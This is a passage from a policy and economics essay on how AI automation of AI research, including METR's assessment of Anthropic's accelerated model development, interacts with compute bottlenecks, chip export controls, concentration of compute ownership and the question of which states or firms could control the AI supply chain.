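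This conclusion could easily change. The fourfold figure is probably too high. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considers it very unlikely that Claude helped as much as having every employee do everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. But the calculation also uses a 2024 study's estimate that methods improve threefold a year. With the sixfold rate that Ho and colleagues found later, the threshold falls to about 9 percent a point, and the survey would put Anthropic almost exactly at the threshold.

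Bottlenecks reduce b in the model. If AI researchers produce ideas faster than a laboratory can test them, making the researchers more capable adds little to the pace of discovery. An acceleration can also end because AI improves only part of the process. Suppose a training run has two equally costly parts, and AI makes one of them a hundred times cheaper but can't improve the other. The run still costs 50.5 percent as much as before. Cunningham and colleagues think such temporary "growth spurts" are likely. Revenue from better models can pay for more chips, which would relieve the bottleneck, but only as fast as factories and power companies can expand.

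### A hundred times the labor and the same chips

How much a shortage of experimental compute would hold back AI researchers depends on the elasticity of substitution between compute and labor. The formula from the earlier example of lost compute works here too. Let E be compute for experiments and L research labor, both equal to 1 at the start, and let research output be

Y = [0.5E^r + 0.5L^r]^(1/r)

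AI now raises L to 100 while E stays at 1. If the elasticity is 0.5, r is −1 and output rises to 1/(0.5 + 0.005), or about 2. If the elasticity is 1, output rises to √100, or 10. If the elasticity is 2, r is 0.5 and output rises to (0.5 + 5)², or about 30.

| Elasticity | Output with 100 times the labor | Gain from doubling experimental compute before automation | Gain from doubling it afterward |
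|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | 33% | 98% |
| 1 | 10 times | 41% | 41% |
| 2 | 30 times | 46% | 8% |

If the elasticity is 0.5, automation makes experimental compute far more valuable, because a laboratory with plenty of AI researchers can almost double its output by doubling the chips it uses for experiments. But the laboratory hardly needs the extra chips if the elasticity is 2.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate this elasticity from how AI companies responded as the price of compute changed relative to researchers' wages. If companies switch heavily to whichever input gets cheaper, the two are good substitutes. Compute and labor are strong substitutes in their baseline model, but the elasticity is near zero in their alternative model, at which a hundredfold increase in labor would add nothing without more compute.

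The baseline measures a laboratory's experimental resources by its total research compute. The alternative adjusts for the growing size of frontier models, on the assumption that researchers have to test ideas at close to full scale. If a laboratory's research compute and the compute needed to train its models both grow tenfold, its experimental resources grow tenfold in the baseline. In the alternative, it can run the same number of useful experiments as before, so the extra chips have not replaced any researchers.

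Neither answer is secure, because the companies publish little about their research compute or wages. The later paper, which Whitfill and Wu wrote with Cunningham and others, calls the pair's earlier results inconclusive. It proposes giving teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and compute and comparing their progress. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster they would go with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both. The binding input probably varies with the work. Researchers can test faster chip software on a few machines, but a new architecture may need a large training run.

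### What METR found at Anthropic

By August 2026, Claude was leading about 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude collaborated on or led more than 90 percent of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously. Anthropic calculated this from about 15,000 tasks in its internal work records, messages and documents from July. It grouped the tasks into 542 categories, had Claude study how staff carried out each one, and had a separate copy of Claude grade the level of automation. Errors in Claude's grading of its own contribution could therefore distort the result.

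Anthropic published the index in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, along with figures on how it oversees AI agents and allocates its compute. The compute figures cover one week in July and compare AI development with safety research. Anthropic cautioned that safety research usually needs less compute than frontier training, so its share of compute doesn't directly measure the effort put into it. The comparison also can't show whether experiments or AI researchers would run short of chips first.

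In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reported that its engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024, but said this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated that if the new code was as good and as concise as the old, the figure still implied that each researcher's output had more than doubled, though some of his colleagues disagreed.

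METR's assessment of Anthropic in autumn 2026 went much further than these internal figures. A team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at the company for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team held about fifteen interviews and examined data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times.

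The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data give 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

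METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training, though staff described "signs of life." Researchers are therefore still a constraint on that work.

METR's assessment found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). But *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that Anthropic's redactions covered the analysis of bottlenecks. The public therefore has to trust METR on which input will bind next. METR took no payment from Anthropic, though it accepted free use of Claude. One team member discussed a role at Anthropic and declined a job offer, and a colleague without that conflict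 reviewed the member's work. Partway through the assessment, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided compute between capabilities and safety.

Anthropic was more cautious in public than in private. In August it reported that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic gave a central estimate of slightly under a twofold speedup in a confidential version of the report, and thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed its early warning threshold.

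Critics have questioned how much credit AI deserves. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but laboratories also use compute for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that Anthropic had a strong incentive to give its more productive researchers more compute for experiments. He uses a model in which

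progress = labor^0.55 × research compute^0.45

This formula has an elasticity of 1. If AI doubles effective labor and the company also doubles its research compute, progress doubles. If compute stays fixed, doubling labor raises progress only 1.46-fold, and doubling progress takes about 3.5 times the labor. Tadepalli concludes that AI accounts for less than half of Anthropic's acceleration and that rules limiting research compute would be effective. His argument relies on Anthropic's incentives, so figures on its experimental compute could confirm or refute it.

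Forecasts of full automation are even less certain. Mowshowitz quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extrapolates Anthropic's index to near full automation by the end of 2027. The index has moved quickly, but the remaining tasks are probably harder to automate than the ones Claude already leads.

### Who would gain power

Anthropic and many supporters of strict chip controls think the United States has limited time to use its lead in compute before AI can fully automate research, according to Rhodium Group. They also argue that the United States can safely slow its own development only if China slows too. Others, including Jensen Huang, Nvidia's former chief executive, regard automated research as another step in the normal development of AI and expect tighter controls to make China self-reliant sooner.

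If AI does the research, a chip embargo becomes more damaging. In the earlier example, a developer that lost 90 percent of its compute kept 18 to 43 percent of its output because its people and other inputs remained. If its research labor also runs on chips, the embargo cuts both labor and experiments by 90 percent, and research output falls to 10 percent at any elasticity. A country with good researchers and few chips would lose the most. DeepSeek's people and methods seem to have made up for 8 to 14 months of missing compute, and automated research would erode that advantage.

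People who expect software gains to outrun hardware think power will go to whoever is ahead when research speeds up. Cunningham and colleagues warn that small differences in technical skill between companies could lead to large gaps in capability and power. Secrecy would also become more valuable. If methods improve sixfold a year, the present pace, a rival that learns of each improvement six months late needs 2.4 times the leader's compute to keep up. If methods improve twice as fast, or 36-fold a year, it needs 6 times as much, which is almost as large as America's present lead over China in chips. At five times the present pace, it would need 88 times as much.

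Automation could make these secrets easier to keep, because AI systems that do research don't leave to join a rival. But it would also make theft more valuable, because a thief who stole such a system's weights could run the current model and, with enough chips to run many copies, use it to help build the next one.

The leader's advantage might also be narrower than its benchmark scores suggest. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to accelerate first in tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics. A company could improve quickly at these but slowly at work that requires judgment or physical experiments. Such a lead could still be dangerous if a state used it to find weaknesses in computer systems.

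Better methods could instead weaken every chokepoint if they spread. A training run that takes 29,000 accelerators today would take about 800 in two years if methods improved sixfold every year. If they improved sixfold every six months, it would take only 22, and no embargo could keep 22 chips out of a country. But those chips would only match today's models, and the leader would have much better ones by then. The calculation also assumes that the methods leak and that they work well on small numbers of chips. Gundlach and colleagues' experiments give reason to doubt the second assumption.

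The argument that chips are the chokepoint needs the fewest assumptions. It requires only that AI do much of the research. A decisive lead in software would also require the leader to keep its methods secret and progress to accelerate well beyond the rate METR observed. If methods spread, it would be harder to keep anyone from reaching a given level of AI for long, but the largest owners of compute could still run the most AI researchers.

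### Whether AI could rebuild the other inputs sooner

Automated research could also weaken the hold on chips by helping other countries replace them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) expects rapid technological progress to cause an "industrial explosion", a sustained speedup in the growth of industry. It models the effort that goes into research as

research effort = cognitive labor^0.7 × other inputs^0.3

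It uses 0.7 because labor makes up about 70 percent of research spending in American data. A hundredfold increase in cognitive labor would therefore raise research effort about 25-fold, before any diminishing returns. This formula also assumes an elasticity of 1. With the same weights but an elasticity of 0.5, the increase would be only about threefold.

Lithography is probably closer to the lower figure, because engineers still have to test their changes on real wafers, which spend months in the factory. If finding the causes of defects took twelve consecutive three-month rounds of testing, it would take three years even with unlimited AI advice. AI could reduce the number of rounds by learning more from each, but it couldn't make a wafer pass through the factory in a day. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* itself allows for delays of a few years between extra research and new technology.

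AI could help sooner with chip design, which engineers already do mostly on computers. Better designs would get more out of the older machines that Chinese factories have. AI might also write replacements for American chip design software, but these would have to predict accurately how a factory's process behaves, and only the factory has the data needed for that.

Mines and refineries would gain less from extra thinking. AI could search for ore, suggest better ways to separate rare earths and design motors that need fewer magnets. Someone would still have to get permits, pour concrete and install equipment. Robots could do more of the building, but their motors would increase demand for rare-earth magnets, whose production China dominates.

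The United States would have far more AI labor than China for this work as long as it kept its lead in compute. China might still get a lot of help from models a year or two behind the frontier, since designing a pump or a refinery doesn't require the best model.

Even with a faster rebuild, China could end up further behind in AI. If AI cut the time China needs for commercial EUV production from 14 years to 10, but AI also advanced twice as fast, those 10 years would bring as much AI progress as 20 years at the old pace.

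## Whether any one state or firm could control the supply

Even a country far ahead in AI depends on others for some of the inputs it needs. American developers use processors made in Taiwan with Dutch machines. Seven holders of these inputs could withhold the most from others.

| Holder | What it can deny, and to whom | Cost to itself | Who can overrule it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US government | Chips, chipmaking tools, design software and rented computing, to China and most other countries | Lost sales, resentful allies, Chinese retaliation | Congress and the courts; allies can refuse to match its rules |
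| China | Refined minerals and magnets, to any industrial country | Little revenue, but customers look for other suppliers | No other government, though resellers can evade its rules |
| Taiwan and TSMC | Fabrication and packaging, to every designer of advanced chips | Most of TSMC's income, and perhaps American protection | Taiwan's government; Washington, through American tools |
| Netherlands and ASML | EUV machines, to every maker of advanced chips | ASML's sales to whoever it cuts off | The Dutch government; Washington, through American parts |
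| Nvidia | AI accelerators, to developers with no other source | Sales, which competitors would take | Washington; TSMC, by refusing to make its chips |
| Large cloud companies | Rented computing, to AI laboratories and other customers | Revenue from very large contracts | Governments where they operate; chip suppliers |
| Leading AI laboratories | Their best models, to anyone | Revenue and records of use | Their governments; the cloud companies they rent from |

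Most of these holders can withhold an input that others need, but can't produce frontier AI alone. ASML, for example, can't make chips with its own machines, because it has no chip designs, no etching or deposition tools and no experience of running a chip factory. Even if it had chips, it would have no model to run on them. TSMC makes and packages processors but needs other companies' designs, memory and machines. Nvidia designs processors but has no factory to make them.

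Nvidia also has less power to deny AI companies compute than its market share suggests. According to Epoch AI, Google holds more AI compute than any other company, mainly because it designs its own accelerators, called TPUs. Anthropic had the equivalent of at least a million H100s at the end of 2025, and about half of that came from Amazon's Trainium2 chips on one campus in Indiana.

The US and Chinese governments come closest to controlling the supply, because companies under their authority build frontier models and run the data centers. They can also overrule those companies. When export controls forced the suspension of Fable 5, Anthropic had the model, but the US government decided whether anyone could use it.

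### Who owns the compute and who uses it

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google alone had about a quarter. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the compute they use.

Together, those two companies and their closest competitors probably used less than half of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20 to 30 percent. The laboratories inside Google and Meta used roughly another 15 percent.

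These estimates are tentative. Chip sellers had delivered the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by then, but only 16 million were running if installation takes three months, and only 12 million if it takes six. Google and Meta don't publish how much of their hardware their AI laboratories get. The rest of the world's AI compute probably serves smaller developers, open-weight models, image and video generators, and the systems that choose advertisements and posts for social media users. A government that took control of all five laboratories would therefore still not control most of the world's AI compute.

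That may soon change. OpenAI has been quadrupling its computing power each year, while the world's total has been tripling. If OpenAI and Anthropic started with a combined 20 percent and both kept quadrupling while the total tripled, they would have about 80 percent within five years. 华尔街见闻's *到2028年，全球大部分AI算力只属于两家公司*, a Chinese financial news item, reports a bolder forecast from Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, who expects the two companies to take half of all new capacity by the end of 2027 and to control most usable AI compute in 2028. Companies that start with less than half of the total can't reach a majority by taking half of each addition, so his forecast requires the two to take well over half of what suppliers add in 2028.

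Signed computing contracts are also concentrated in two firms. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) counts $730 billion for OpenAI and $672 billion for Anthropic. The total includes optional amounts that the buyers may never use. It also understates the computing power of Google and Meta, which build most of their own data centers and have less need for such contracts.

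Once two laboratories use most of the world's AI compute, they can expand only as fast as the whole industry does. Epoch AI calculates that for their compute to keep quadrupling each year after that, investment would have to more than double annually, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. It thinks this would be possible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

### Landlords and tenants

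A company that owns data centers could stop renting them out and use the chips for its own models. In 2026, however, xAI agreed to rent Anthropic all of Colossus 1, equivalent to about 300,000 H100s, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. Epoch AI thinks Anthropic may be paying a large premium. If so, the chips were worth more to the company with the better model, and xAI gained more by renting them out than by using them to compete. Meta's recovery after Llama 4 suggests that an owner can catch up with the laboratories, though not cheaply.

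Cutting off a laboratory would also be expensive for its supplier. OpenAI accounts for all of the roughly $300 billion of contracts that AIStockWire lists for Oracle, and Oracle would struggle to find another customer that large. Laboratories are tied to their suppliers too. The tracker marks $442 billion of Anthropic's commitments as non-cancelable, although Anthropic can leave its agreements with Google, Amazon and Microsoft if the supplier commits a serious breach and doesn't fix it. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, so the commitments equal about eleven years of spending at that rate.

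The laboratories could instead own their compute. In *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom*, Klein (2026) argues that they are already turning into hyperscalers, the largest data center companies. Epoch AI reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic are interested in owning compute and that Anthropic planned to buy many TPUs in 2026. In *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, Hutcheson (2026) concludes from Anthropic's expansion that a lack of money probably won't stop them soon. But a laboratory that buys TPUs instead of renting compute would depend on Google, a direct competitor, for hardware.

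A crash would favor the current owners. Wheeler (2026) warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* that a bust like the railroad busts could let dominant companies absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. A laboratory with falling revenue and hundreds of billions of dollars in fixed commitments would be an obvious takeover target. The most likely buyers would be companies that also earn money from advertising, shopping or office software.

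### Many companies, two countries

Model development looks competitive when measured by company but concentrated when measured by country. Suppose two countries each have ten equally productive laboratories. Each laboratory has 5 percent of the market, so the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index by firm is 20 × 5², or 500. Each country has 50 percent, so the index by country is 2 × 50², or 5,000.

The real figures are close to this. Akimitsu gives an index of about 490 by developer for 2025. Of the 164 models in that year's sample, 79 came from China and 68 from the United States, so the index by country was at least 4,040. The country index was about 2,977 in 2023. The higher 2026 figure given earlier is based on only 23 models.

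A sample with 164 models in one year defines the frontier broadly. Goujon and colleagues note that every model to set a new record on the Epoch Capabilities Index since 2023 was American. If only those models are counted, the concentration index by country is 10,000, the maximum. A company looking for a good, cheap model can choose among many developers in two countries, but a defense ministry that wants the best model may have to get it from the United States.

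Compute ownership is also more concentrated by country than by firm. If Google holds 25 percent, Meta 10 percent and the other three large owners 12 percent each, the five add about 1,160 to the concentration index by firm. All five are American, so the index by country counts them as a single 71 percent share, which adds 5,041.

The index by firm is more useful to a customer worried about prices, because a developer that charges too much loses business to the others. The index by country matters more to a government worried about losing access, because a US government order would apply to every American laboratory at once, leaving a third country with only Chinese models and whatever it could build itself.

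### What antitrust law can reach

Akimitsu argues that American antitrust authorities have the least power over the most concentrated markets. They can review mergers among American cloud companies and AI developers, whose markets fall below the threshold for high concentration. But ASML is Dutch, TSMC is Taiwanese, and an American court can't order China to open its refineries to competitors.

Location is only part of the explanation. ASML needed American clearance in 2013 to buy Cymer, a California company that makes light sources for lithography. The Federal Trade Commission sued in 2021 to stop Nvidia from buying the chip designer Arm, and Nvidia gave up the deal two months later. American law can also reach Nvidia's 86 percent share of the accelerator market.

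Finding a remedy is harder. A competition authority can block a purchase, forbid exclusive contracts or break up a company, but it can't create a second maker of EUV machines. Breaking up a company also leaves its country's share of the supply unchanged. If a court divided Google's data centers among five American companies, customers might get better prices, but the US government could still cut off just as much of the world's compute. Governments that want more competition in the most concentrated markets have to pay for new suppliers, while those that want to exploit the concentration use export controls.

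### A government that takes over its country's compute

The US government has the most to gain from taking over domestic compute, because most of the world's advanced AI clusters are on American soil. It could nationalize them, or license every large data center and decide who used it and for what. Licensing would be much cheaper, because the government could leave the bill with the owners. If it nationalized the data centers, it would have to take over that bill. The biggest American technology companies will spend some $670 billion on compute in 2026, about 2 percent of the country's economic output, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues.

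Either policy would give Washington control of the chips already installed, but their importance would fade quickly without new ones. If the world's AI compute triples every year, a country that holds three-quarters of it today and receives no more would have 25 percent after one year and about 8 percent after two. Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands would be unlikely to cut the United States off completely, since their companies rely on American customers, designs and tools, but they could demand a say in how Washington used the chips. Nationalization would not give Washington control of data centers in China.

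Goujon and colleagues say China is the only nation that could credibly become highly self-sufficient on its own. They score countries from 0 to 4 on each layer of the technology, based mostly on market shares. The second column below covers the other G7 countries and American partners such as Taiwan and South Korea.

| Layer | United States | Its partners | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical raw materials | 0.1 | 0.2 | 3.0 |
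| Energy | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Semiconductors | 0.7 | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Cloud infrastructure | 3.1 | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| AI models | 2.5 | 0.2 | 2.7 |

The United States scores barely higher than China in semiconductors, and its partners account for nearly all of their combined lead over China. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the United States because the score averages equipment, materials and fabrication but leaves out chip design. However, a country can't benefit from good chip designs unless it has somewhere to make the chips.

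China has a credible path to controlling the supply through its toolmakers, but it may be long. Foreign companies still have about three-quarters of the Chinese market for chipmaking equipment, but the top five foreign firms' sales have been shrinking by about 3 percent a year, while those of China's top five have grown by 36 percent. If the whole market followed those rates, Chinese suppliers would overtake foreign ones in a little over three years. Their gains would probably come from etching and deposition tools, and China would still lack the lithography machines that forecasters do not expect until the 2030s.

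If China succeeded, other countries could no longer block its AI development, but it would not gain the power to block theirs. The United States and its partners would still control their own AI.

### A coalition that pools its vetoes

The United States and its partners together have almost everything frontier AI requires except refined minerals. Phillips-Robins and colleagues propose that democracies form a network to build and govern AI, without a formal organization or agreement on every policy. They argue that the United States can't build the world's AI infrastructure alone, because its grid is short of capacity, local opposition is growing, and many customers want or are legally required to keep their data in their own countries. The United States, its main allies and India generate nearly three times as much electricity as the United States alone. The Trump administration's Pax Silica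 initiative similarly aims to secure parts of the AI supply chain with partner countries.

Such a coalition could cut off a rival's supply more easily than it could direct the supply, because one member can block a rival alone, but all of them have to cooperate to supply each other. If five governments each had a 95 percent chance of keeping to an agreement in any given year, independently of the others, the chance that all five would keep to it for five years would be about 28 percent.

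The coalition's members have reasons to leave, because the costs fall unevenly. China provided nearly a third of ASML's revenue in 2025, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*. The American bill puts up to $9 billion of sales at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). That is just over 1 percent of what the largest American technology companies will spend on compute this year, so the coalition could afford to compensate ASML.

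Money wouldn't determine who decides on export controls. The Dutch foreign minister said in Beijing on November 25 that the Netherlands must make its own decisions on them, according to People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026). The Chinese state-owned outlet has an interest in publicizing the dispute, but Dutch ministers have said much the same at home.

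Members would also have to agree on who gets the chips when there aren't enough. Some are already hedging. France and the United Arab Emirates are pursuing a joint data center venture worth more than $30 billion, and Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney has urged middle powers to work together. Phillips-Robins and colleagues call allied worries about American reliability understandable but still consider American technology and capital indispensable. If they are right, the allies will probably stay and bargain, and Washington would lead the coalition but be unable to command it.

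### A company that makes its own chips

A single company could try to own the whole chain to avoid paying another monopoly's markup. When one monopoly sells to another, each adds its own. Suppose customers will buy 100 − P units of computing at price P, and production costs nothing. A company that both makes the chips and runs the data centers earns most by charging 50 and selling 50 units, for a profit of 2,500. If separate monopolies control the two stages, the chipmaker charges 50, the data center company charges customers 75, and they sell only 25 units, for a combined profit of 1,875. The integrated company earns more and its customers pay less, so it could expand at its competitors' expense.

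Google has gone furthest. It designs accelerators, owns about a quarter of the world's AI compute, trains frontier models and has a subsidiary that builds power supplies for data centers. SpaceX has data centers, gas turbines and models but buys its accelerators from Nvidia.

Google designs its TPUs, but TSMC makes them, and their high-bandwidth memory comes from the same few suppliers that everyone else uses. To replace TSMC, Google would have to buy machines from ASML and learn to run a leading-edge factory, which Intel and Samsung have found hard even after decades in the business. TSMC would lose a large customer if it refused to make TPUs, but it could fill the same production lines with Nvidia's orders.

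Google also sells compute to its rivals. About half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, whose customers include Anthropic. Those customers help pay for the next generation of chips. If Google turned them away, they would buy from Amazon, Microsoft or Nvidia instead, and American antitrust authorities would have a strong reason to investigate.
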